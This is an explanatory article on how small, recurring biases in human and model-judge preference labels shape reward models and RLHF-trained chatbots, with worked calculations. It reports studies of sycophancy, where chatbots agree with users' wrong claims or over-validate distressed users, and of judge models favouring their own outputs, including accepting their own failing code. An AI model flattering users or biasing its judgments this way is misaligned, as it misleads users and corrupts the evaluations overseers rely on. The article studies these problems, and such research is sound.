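# Small recurring preference shifts and their effect on learned reward models

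## How does a reward model learn from comparisons?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Chatbot developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of training methods for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: people judge a language model's answers, developers fit a reward model to those judgments, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

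Raters' judgments reflect more than the quality of the answers. A rater may slightly prefer answers that agree with the user or sound warm, and this preference may appear mainly on one kind of question. It hardly matters in a single comparison, but if it recurs in the same direction over thousands of comparisons, the reward model may score the favoured feature higher, and the finished chatbot may show more of it. The size of the effect depends on how the comparisons are converted into scores and how those scores shape the chatbot's behaviour.

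### From labels to rewards

A reward model learns from preference labels, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater preferred. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers collect comparisons largely because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The label is relative, so the preferred answer may just be the less wrong of the two. It is also coarse. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the training used only which side of the middle they had chosen. Many developers now use a language model as the rater, giving it the prompt, the two answers and some grading instructions, and recording its choice as the label.

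Getting from labels to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry and to later statistical work on players and their contests. Each contestant has a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to a reward r turns this into

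P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here y and y′ are two answers to the same prompt, and P is the probability that y is preferred to y′. If the two rewards are equal, P is 0.50. If y's reward is higher by 1, P is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, P is about 0.88. The difference in reward equals the log-odds of the preference, ln(P/(1 − P)).

The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. The loss for each label is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the rejected answer has the higher score. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss across labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

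Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 73 of them prefer y. Call the reward difference d. The total loss is −73 ln σ(d) − 27 ln(1 − σ(d)), and its slope with respect to d is 100σ(d) − 73. The slope is zero when σ(d) = 0.73, so the best-fitting difference is ln(73/27), or about 0.99. If 60 raters had preferred y, it would be ln(60/40), or about 0.41. In the ideal case, fitting does no more than find the reward differences whose implied probabilities match the frequencies in the labels.

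Real datasets rarely contain a hundred labels for the same two answers. Because one network scores the answers to every prompt, it in effect fits preference frequencies across many similar pairs, and only approximately. It could therefore also learn a small preference that isn't visible in any single pair.

### Only differences within a prompt count

Adding 5 to the reward of both answers does not change the probability the formula gives, so the labels cannot determine the overall level of the scores on a prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) define two reward functions as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. They state that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal behaviour.

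If a reward model gave 5 extra points to every answer to questions from people in distress, no comparison could reveal it, because both answers in every pair would get the bonus. The bonus would also do no harm, because an answer competes only with other answers to the same question. The labels therefore can't confirm or refute a claim that the reward model "overrates answers to distressed people." A claim they could test is that the model overrates answers that open with sympathy relative to answers to the same questions that do not.

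Adding a constant to every score on a prompt can matter when a procedure compares scores across prompts. Lambert describes such a procedure for rejection sampling, where developers generate several answers to each prompt and train the language model further on those with the best scores. They can keep the top answer for each prompt or the top scores in the whole pool. In his example of five prompts with four answers each, picking the five best scores overall takes two answers from the third prompt and none from the fifth. If all four scores on the fifth prompt rose by 0.3, the same rule would take two answers from the fifth prompt and none from the first, even though the score differences within each prompt had not changed. Keeping the top answer for each prompt would give the same selection as before, because that rule compares scores only within a prompt.

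### From rewards to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, it is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. The reference policy is the model before anyone optimises it against the reward model. During optimisation, developers subtract from the reward model's score a penalty for departing from the reference policy. They do this because the reward model is accurate only on answers fairly similar to those it has seen, and because the language model could otherwise end up giving only a handful of high-scoring answers. The departure is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ is the strength of this KL penalty.

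For a fixed reward model this trade-off has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/λ).

Here x is the prompt, π_ref(y|x) is the probability of answer y under the reference policy, and π*(y|x) is its probability at the optimum. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. If only two answers are available, and they start out equally likely with rewards 1 apart, they end up at about 73% to 27% when λ is 1 and about 88% to 12% when λ is 0.5. Adding a constant to both rewards multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels, so the missing level of the scores does not matter here either.

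(The symbols vary between papers. Rafailov and colleagues write β for λ, while others write β for its inverse, so that a large β can mean weak or strong optimisation depending on whom one reads.)

The formula describes an ideal that practical training algorithms approach only if they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a reward model and requires no further training. The developer draws N answers from the language model, scores them all, and shows the user the one with the highest score. The reward model has no effect when N = 1, but when N = 64 the user sees the highest-scoring of 64 answers, so whatever the reward model favours has many more chances to appear.

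### A preference that moves from 0.50 to 0.53

Lambert gives an example of two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The other begins "That sounds really stressful", calls the reaction normal, and suggests practising once and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember.

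The prompt belongs to a prompt class, a recognisable group of prompts, in this case questions from people in distress. Opening with sympathy is a response pattern, a feature that some answers have and others lack. Only one of the two answers has it, so they form a mixed pair. Shapira and colleagues, who study agreement with a user's false belief, argue that only mixed pairs can push the rewards of the two groups of answers apart. A comparison between two sympathetic answers can show which gives better advice, but the effect of sympathy cancels out because both answers have it. The quantity to watch is the reward gap, which is the average reward of answers with the pattern minus that of answers without it, on the same prompts.

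A rater who chooses the warm answer for the panicking user may be right, since its advice may be better and sympathy may be what the user needs. A preference shift is a change in how likely a rater is to prefer one answer, caused by something other than the quality the label is meant to record. A shift that keeps the same direction over many comparisons is systematic, unlike random label noise.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a small case. They hypothesise that raters under sustained strain come to favour emotionally validating answers. In one of their illustrations, raters make a fifth of the labels under such conditions, and the strain raises the probability of preferring the validating answer by 15 percentage points. Averaged over all the labels, that is a rise of 3 points. If the two answers were otherwise an even match,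 the preference moves from 0.50 to 0.53, and the fitted reward difference moves from zero to

ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12.

The values are illustrative, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress, and the equation holds for a reward model that fits this one pair perfectly.

A three-point change in probability corresponds to a larger change in the reward difference when the probability is close to 0 or 1, because log-odds change faster there. Moving from 0.50 to 0.53 takes a change of about 0.12, while moving from 0.90 to 0.93 takes about 0.39. The example is simpler to follow through training if the reward is fixed and the probabilities vary, so we assume that sympathetic answers receive an undeserved 0.12 on every prompt in the class. The probability that raters prefer the sympathetic answer then rises from 50% to 53% for an evenly matched pair, and from 80% to about 82% for a pair in which they already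 favored it.

We also assume that questions from people in distress make up 2% of all prompts, and that 5% of the answers to them open with sympathy before optimisation. Rewards for different answers to the same prompt are assumed to have a standard deviation of 1, so the undeserved bonus is about an eighth of a standard deviation. None of these numbers is measured, so any results calculated from them describe a hypothetical system.

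Suppose developers collect 100,000 comparisons, with prompts in the proportions above and both answers drawn independently from the reference policy. About 2,000 comparisons fall in the prompt class. The chance that exactly one of the two answers opens with sympathy is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, which leaves about 190 mixed pairs. If the two answers in each pair were otherwise equally likely to win, the sympathetic answer would win about 101 times instead of 95, a change of about six labels out of 100,000.

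### Four things "accumulate" can mean

It is tempting to say that such a lean "accumulates", but the word covers four different processes.

One is that evidence accumulates. With a hundred times as many comparisons, developers would have about 19,000 mixed pairs instead of 190. Random errors would largely cancel while the lean remained, so the reward model would have a firmer basis for the bonus, though the bonus would still be 0.12.

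The lean can also affect more prompts. If the prompt class grew from 2% to 10% of prompts, or if raters began to favour sympathy on ordinary questions too, more users would encounter the effect. The reward gap on any single prompt would be no larger, but the total effect on users could be larger.

When developers optimise more strongly, by lowering λ or raising N, a fixed bonus of 0.12 has more influence on which answers come out. Sympathetic openings then become more common, even though the labels and the reward model have not changed.

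Repetition can make the shift itself grow only when training is repeated in rounds. Casper and colleagues note that in practice developers repeat the three steps of RLHF, and Lambert describes contracts under which labels arrive in weekly batches, with a strong preference for labels on answers from the current family of models. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages. Suppose each round uses the last round's optimised model as its new reference policy, and raters lean the same way again. By the formula for the optimum, the second round multiplies probabilities that the first has already tilted, so the exponents add. At the same λ, two rounds with an undeserved bonus of 0.12 each tilt the answers as far as one round with a bonus of 0.24. If developers instead return to the original reference policy each time and fit one reward model to all the labels so far, the second batch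 adds evidence for the same bonus of 0.12 without increasing it.

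## Why would judgments lean the same way on one kind of prompt?

Raters make mistakes for many reasons, and most of these mistakes lean in no particular direction. A lean recurs only when many raters share its cause. If it recurs mainly on questions from people in distress, the cause must also be related to those questions. Researchers have proposed several candidates: strain on the raters, preferences for familiar wording and for answers that agree with the user, and, when a language model does the rating, a preference for text that resembles its own. They have measured all of these except strain, which fits the worked example best.

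### Strain on the raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose illustrative numbers gave the shift from 0.50 to 0.53, hypothesize that sustained strain at work changes what data labellers reward. Researchers and journalists have described content moderators and safety labellers who review large volumes of violent and abusive material, on insecure contracts and with little psychological support. A rater under this strain would favour answers that immediately acknowledge the user's feelings, validate them unconditionally, mirror them, and stay with them for a long time before turning to advice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this response pattern "survival level emotional authenticity". They draw on psychological work suggesting that people treat their own mood as information when they evaluate something, and on attachment theory, which links distress to a search for closeness and safety.

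Strain could affect preference labels in two ways. Workers may rotate between safety labelling and preference ranking for the same vendor, and carry strain from one job to the other. Alternatively, preference ranking may itself be distressing, because some prompts concern self-harm, abuse or violence. If strain carries over between jobs, a rater's preferences should depend on earlier assignments, possibly with a delay. If the ranking itself causes the strain, preferences should drift within a session as the recent share of disturbing prompts rises. In both cases, the shift should be close to zero where the rater's mood has no bearing on the choice, as with a request to convert miles to kilometres.

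The hypothesis comes with five predictions:

1. The more disturbing content raters have seen, the more they prefer unconditionally validating answers.
2. In trained models, the pattern is strongest on prompts about trauma, loneliness and attachment, and weakest on neutral requests for information.
3. Models whose raters came from different populations and worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and converge on neutral ones.
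4. On distress prompts, affected models give much more validation relative to redirection (coping strategies, resources, problem solving) than models trained under standard conditions.
5. On prompts at the border between emotional support and a safety refusal, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards supportive engagement and away from formulaic refusals.

The paper reports no rater data. Its evidence about strain comes mainly from moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim that any preference rater changed in this way. Nobody therefore knows whether the shift exists or how large it would be.

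Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four concern finished models, which could differ in emotional style for other reasons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list four such reasons: a company may have aimed for emotional engagement, features such as voice may create a sense of closeness, users may read emotions into a model that shows none, and system prompts or later training may alter the style. They propose auditing model outputs, but accept that an audit could reveal the pattern without its cause.

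The second prediction seems to me the weakest test of the five.

The hypothesis is tested against a benchmark in which training makes a model warmer by a similar amount on every kind of prompt. But even well-rested raters might reward sympathy more on a question about a bereavement than on one about tax, because sympathy is more appropriate there. A model trained on their labels would show the concentration of warmth that the hypothesis predicts, even though the raters weren't tired.

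*ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of "social sycophancy" in language models, provides the closest real data on this kind of prompt. It covers 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred answers showed significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but did not differ on two other measures. These results show a lean towards validation on roughly the right prompts, but the comparison cannot distinguish strain from ordinary kindness, or an undeserved preference from a deserved one.

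The difference in how often validation appears in preferred and rejected answers does not directly give the probability that the validating answer is preferred within a pair. That probability also depends on how many pairs are mixed, meaning that only one of the two answers contains validation. Suppose validation were 3 percentage points more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. If half of all pairs were mixed, the validating answer would be preferred in 53% of them. If only a tenth were mixed, it would be preferred in 65%.

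### Familiar wording

Raters can favor text that reads the way they expect even when they are not under strain. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer things they have encountered before and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the resulting preference for familiar text "typicality bias". They measure how typical an answer is by the probability assigned to it by a base model, which is a language model trained to predict text but not trained on preferences.

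Their main test uses HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with matching correctness ratings. They measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under a base model, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the helpfulness ratings. The more typical answer tended to get the higher rating. The coefficient, α, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

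An answer that was one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of winning. For an otherwise even pair, that raises its probability of winning from 0.50 to about 0.59, roughly three times the shift in the worked example. The assumption that pairs are otherwise even may not hold, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity. Familiar wording is often clearer, so part of α may reflect quality that raters were right to reward.

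Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the base model assigned the preferred answer the higher probability in four other datasets, this time without matching answers on correctness. The rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, depending on the dataset and the base model. GPT-4 labeled one of the four, UltraFeedback, so that result is not evidence about human reading habits.

If a reward model learns this bias, the effect on the optimised model has an exact form. Write the reward as r_true + α·log π_ref, where r_true is the part that reflects quality, and put it into the formula for the optimum. The factor exp(r/λ) splits into exp(r_true/λ) and exp(α·log π_ref/λ), and the second of these equals π_ref raised to the power α/λ. Multiplying by the π_ref already in the formula gives

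π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/λ) · exp(r_true(x,y)/λ).

When α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely. If three equally good jokes have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, an exponent of 2 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%. As the exponent grows, the model eventually tells the same joke almost every time. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gives the same one each time.

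The measured α can't be inserted directly into the exponent because the two are on different scales. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the exponent acts on the log-probability of the whole answer. With λ at 0.1, inserting 0.57 would give an exponent of 6.7. If every answer were 200 tokens long, the matching coefficient on the whole answer would be 0.57/200, or about 0.003, and the exponent would be only about 1.03. The HelpSteer result is much stronger evidence that the bias exists than it is for any particular amount of narrowing.

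Zhang and colleagues do not break the bias down by prompt class. Its effects could still differ between classes, because typicality acts as a tie-breaker and so matters most where many answers are about equally good, as with jokes and stories. For questions from people in distress, even the direction of the effect is unclear. "That sounds really stressful" is a stock phrase, so a bias towards typical wording should favour it. But only 5% of answers in the worked example open with sympathy, so a bias towards likely answers might work against it.

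### Agreement with the user

The best-known lean in preference data is towards answers that agree with the user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recount that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human preference data in 2023 and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's views. This offered a simple explanation for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. But users are often right, and raters should prefer an answer that agrees with a correct claim.

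A newer study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), takes this into account. It sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three human-labelled datasets and kept those in which the user makes a claim. A language model classified each claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and scored each answer from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit endorsement). On a test set of 299 answers, the model agreed with the majority of three human labellers about 92% of the time.

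In many pairs, the two answers had the same score. Among the remaining pairs, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. It won about 52.5% of the time in the third dataset, Community Alignment, which had annotators from five countries.

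The averages combine kinds of claim with very different results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a margin, which is the share of all pairs, including ties, where the preferred answer is the more agreeable one, minus the share where it is the less agreeable one. For valid factual claims, the margin was about 14 percentage points in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 4 points in Community Alignment. Much of this preference for agreement is probably deserved, since the claims are valid. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement is a fault, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

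Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. This fits Community Alignment well but fits Chatbot Arena less well, because the largest margin there in their main comparison is on claims the users got wrong. One possible reason is that Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, so the claims being corrected are their own.

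The margin also varied with the stakes of the conversation. From low to high stakes, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. So the lean varies by prompt class, but predicting it also requires knowing who did the labelling and what instructions they had.

Some data lean against agreement instead. In the dataset examined in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 5.93% of the preferred answers show agreement, compared with 6.41% of the rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorses a user's false premise, that answer is preferred only 10.6% of the time.

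Careful instructions may reduce this shared lean. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators were guided to focus on substance and wrote down the reasons for their choices. Only 1.4% of those reasons mentioned factors related to sycophancy, and 5.9% mentioned style. These written reasons are weak evidence, since people do not always know what sways them. Zhang and colleagues found that the preferred answer in the HelpSteer2 data was the more typical one in 56% to 61% of pairs, though quality may explain some of that.

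### Judge models

Using a language model as the rater removes the effects of fatigue and wounded pride, but it introduces another source of recurring lean. The quirks of many human raters partly offset one another, whereas if a single model labels an entire dataset, any consistent pattern in its choices affects labels throughout.

The most studied pattern is a judge's preference for its own output or that of related models. This bias is difficult to measure because the judge's own family may have written the better answer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of openly available models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from the same four families, 9,312 times in all. They first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. That measure mostly reflected which family wrote better answers, so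 it made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look unbiased.

Awuni and colleagues then compared the judges on answers from the same family. Every family now received more support from its own judge than from the other three, with gaps ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. On average, a family received 55.1% support from its own judge and 48.3% from the others. The difference persisted when they controlled for human judgments of quality.

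Familiarity may explain part of it. The judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable per token as text from other families, and accounting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not treat this as proof that familiarity causes the effect, but it resembles typicality bias, with the judge's expectations in place of the base model's. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias in the medical evaluation described in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies text style and the judge's post-training data as two influences on self-preference.

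Judges differ widely in how they rate their own answers, and some underrate them. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine judges' scores with human scores for the same answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers by an amount comparable to 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. Llama 3 8B underrated its own. A wider comparison in *UDA* (2025) found biases ranging from −38% to +90% across judges on one benchmark, relative to other judges' ratings of the same answers.

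The lean seems to vary by topic, though there is less evidence on this. Awuni and colleagues found an average lift of 3.9 points on one collection of prompts and 7.7 on two others combined. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that most judges favoured themselves more on open-ended questions than on summaries, but the summarisation datasets were also older, which might explain the difference.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) report the result closest to the distress example in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They studied judges that check answers against a list of yes-or-no criteria. On a benchmark of medical conversations, self-preference moved models' scores by up to 10 points, and it was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. Communication and emergency referrals involve tone and urgency,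 which also matter in answers to people in distress. The 10-point figure is a change in checklist scores and can't be converted into a preference per pair. However, when they compared formats on an instruction-following benchmark, self-preference was markedly worse when the judge chose between two answers, which is how preference labels are made.

The pattern can also appear when answers are objectively checkable, so subjectivity alone does not explain it. On programming problems with automatic tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to accept its own failing solutions as those of unrelated models, while Gemma 3 27B showed almost no difference. GPT-5's verdicts on those problems were still 97% correct overall.

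The judge's instructions can introduce a lean too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on judgments made with the rubrics. Under 20 such rubrics, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% under rubrics that stressed the opposite values. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause problems. When they chose 20 values at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

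A rubric like this affects some prompts more than others, since an instruction to be supportive changes little in a comparison of two sorting algorithms. Emotional validation was the most common form of sycophancy among the 50 values whose judges most favoured sycophantic answers, appearing for 86% of them. A developer could therefore produce the lean in the worked example by asking a judge to reward empathy, even without strained raters.

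### How large are these leans per pair?

The reward differences below are calculated from published percentages and odds ratios, for the results that allow it, and are on the same scale as the worked example. They assume an ideal fit and include any part of each preference that is deserved.

| Lean | Chance that the favoured answer wins | Reward difference | Does it vary by kind of prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
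| Strain on raters (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk) | 50% → 53% (assumed) | 0.12 | Expected on distress prompts, but untested |
| Agreement, Community Alignment (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | 52.5% | 0.10 | Yes, and it reverses for some invalid claims |
| Agreement, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | 59% | 0.35–0.36 | Yes, differently in each dataset |
| Familiar wording, per standard deviation (Zhang and colleagues) | 50% → 59% | 0.35–0.39 | Unknown |
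| Own family, Llama judge (Awuni and colleagues) | 50.9% → 54.2% | 0.13 | Unknown for Llama alone |
| Own family, Gemma judge (Awuni and colleagues) | 45.9% → 54.3% | 0.34 | Unknown for Gemma alone |

The preference for agreement in Community Alignment and the Llama judge's preference for its own family are about as small as the lean in the example. The preference for familiar wording, the preference for agreement in the other two datasets, and the Gemma judge's preference for its own family are about three times as large. Some leans are large. The 23.4-point margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena means that the more agreeable answer won at least 62% of the pairs without a tie, and the most self-favouring judges in *UDA* have much larger leans than any in the table. None of these measurements isolates questions from people in distress, so a lean of 0.12 on those questions remains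 an assumption.

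## Why do small shifts in one direction not average out?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a short calculation to answer an objection to their own hypothesis about strained raters. The objection is that developers can collect hundreds of thousands of preference labels from raters who differ in mood, background and taste, and this variety might dilute a lean among some raters until it no longer matters.

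### What dilution depends on

Let p₀ be the probability that an unstrained rater prefers the sympathetic answer, and δ the amount that strain adds to it. If strained raters make a fraction f of the labels, the probability that a label favours the sympathetic answer is

(1 − f)·p₀ + f·(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ.

In the worked example, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, so the shift is 0.03. The formula does not include the number of labels, so if strained raters make a fifth of them, the shift is 3 points whether there are a thousand labels or ten million.

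The unstrained majority dilutes the strained raters' 15-point lean to 3 points overall. If strained raters made only 2% of the labels, the shift would be 0.3 points. But reducing the shift this way requires changing the mix of raters, and ordering more labels from the same vendors does not change it.

The relevant f is the fraction within the prompt class. Suppose a strained team makes 20% of all labels but 60% of the labels on questions from people in distress, because its vendor sends it most of the sensitive material. For those questions, f is 0.6 and the shift is 0.09.

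Shifts in opposite directions cancel. If another fifth of the labels shifted by 15 points towards blunt answers, the aggregate would return to 0.50. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that if the effects of raters' moods are independent and centred on a stable preference, they act like ordinary noise and fade as the dataset grows. Their argument depends on a shift that persists in one direction, but raters don't have to influence one another for that to happen.

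### Random flips and directional shifts

Careless clicks affect labels differently. In the usual model of random error, which *ROPO* (2024) sets out formally, every label has the same probability η of flipping, whichever answer the rater preferred. A true preference p then appears in the data as

(1 − η)·p + η·(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2η)(p − 0.5).

With a flip rate of 10%, a true preference probability of 0.70 becomes 0.63 + 0.03, or 0.66. The flips move it a fifth of the way toward 0.50. They leave a tie unchanged and cannot reverse a preference unless more than half the labels flip.

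| True probability of preferring the sympathetic answer | With 10% random flips | With a 3-point lean towards sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.48 | 0.484 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

When raters have a clear preference, random label flips do slightly more damage than a small shift in one direction. The shift causes harm in close cases, where it turns a tie into a preference or makes the slightly worse answer win. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the recorded preferences, including any shift in them, so the estimate still favors the better answer only if the errors are random flips.

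A bias towards whichever answer appears first averages out if developers shuffle the order, because each answer then benefits half the time. Shuffling doesn't cancel out a bias towards sympathy, because the more sympathetic answer benefits in either position.

Random label flips do fairly little harm to reward models. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with 25% of its labels corrupted at random scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models favour the better answer, compared with 0.843 with the original labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped up to 30% of labels and found that the models' predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5, as the formula implies. Neither result covers labels that lean towards one response pattern. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested "systematic shift noise", which did almost no harm, but this simulates calibration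 errors in the ratings rather than a preference for one kind of answer.

Uniform flipping is an idealisation. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. The contrast with shifts in one direction still holds when flip rates vary by prompt, because a tie on a prompt remains a tie at any flip rate if flips are equally likely in both directions.

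### When the lean outgrows the sampling error

In a small sample, chance can hide a lean. If the two answers in each pair are equally good, the share of n independent labels that favours the sympathetic one has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. With 100 labels this is 0.05, so chance typically moves the result further than a lean of 0.03 does. The two are equal when

n = (0.5/0.03)² ≈ 278.

With n labels, the typical total error is √(0.03² + 0.25/n), where 0.03 is the shift in one direction and 0.25/n is the variance from random noise. More labels reduce only the random part, so the total never falls below 0.03. Beyond 278 labels, the shift is the larger part of the error.

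| Independent labels | Standard error | Lean divided by standard error | Typical total error | Unshifted labels giving the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.6 | 0.058 | 74 |
| 278 | 0.030 | 1.0 | 0.042 | 139 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 1.9 | 0.034 | 217 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 6 | 0.030 | 270 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 60 | 0.030 | 278 |

With 10,000 labels, a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.54 and excludes the true value of 0.50. No number of shifted labels can estimate the true value more accurately than 278 unshifted ones.

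Only mixed pairs in the prompt class count towards n. The 100,000 comparisons in the worked example contain about 190 of them, which is below the crossover of 278. Reaching it would take about 146,000 comparisons. Even a very large dataset can therefore contain few comparisons that bear on how much sympathy is worth. The lean is still present on average, but chance could cancel or reverse it in any one dataset.

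Survey researchers call the same problem the Big Data Paradox. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared surveys of Covid vaccination with official counts. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, even though its margin of error was tiny. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. In April, the large survey had been no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. Its bias came largely from who took part, whereas strain would change the judgments themselves, but a larger sample doesn't remove either kind of bias.

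A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objects that no single number measures a survey's usefulness. It puts the survey's effective size in the thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week when the purpose is to divide resources between regions. The same objection applies to preference labels. Ten thousand labels with the lean may be only as useful as 270 without it for judging sympathetic answers against blunt ones. They could be nearly as useful as ten thousand for learning which of two sympathetic answers gives better advice, because the lean cancels when both answers are sympathetic.

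### Raters who share conditions

The crossover at 278 assumes independent labels. Raters who work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same material may err together, in which case each additional rater adds less information. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ,

where n is now the number of raters in a cluster and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike their judgments are than those of raters from different clusters. Dividing the number of raters by D gives the number of independent raters who would produce an equally precise average.

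Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters from five vendors, in clusters of 200, with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. A small ρ has such a large effect because each rater has a little in common with 199 others. As a cluster grows, its effective size approaches 1/ρ, which here is ten independent raters. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same limit for committees. Hiring more people at the same five vendors could therefore never raise the total effective size above 50.

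When Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise ρ from 0 to 0.1 and then 0.2, the mean shift fδ stays at 0.03, but the effective number of raters falls from 1,000 to 48 and then 25. This makes the shift harder to detect. At ρ = 0.1, the standard error rises from 0.016 to 0.072, more than twice the shift, and the crossover moves from 278 raters to about 5,800.

However, correlation between raters can shift the preferences in a single dataset by chance. Under the same assumptions, the tendencies that raters share within each of the five vendors would typically shift the overall preference by about 7 points in either direction, even if strain had no effect on average. A reward model trained on that dataset could learn this chance shift too. Adding vendors would reduce the shift, but adding raters at the same vendors would hardly help.

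Nobody has measured ρ for preference raters, and 0.1 is only an illustration. The nearest evidence concerns demographic groups. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimated how each of 1,394 raters in a public dataset used the rating scale, then tested whether this was linked to six characteristics such as age, region and education. Only gender showed a reliable link, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in raters' baseline scores. Demographic groups may therefore be weak clusters, but vendors and working conditions could be stronger ones.

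Votes from a single rater who judges many pairs can also form a cluster. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 20 pairs of stories. In 12 of 18 analyses, their votes varied more between readers than between pairs.

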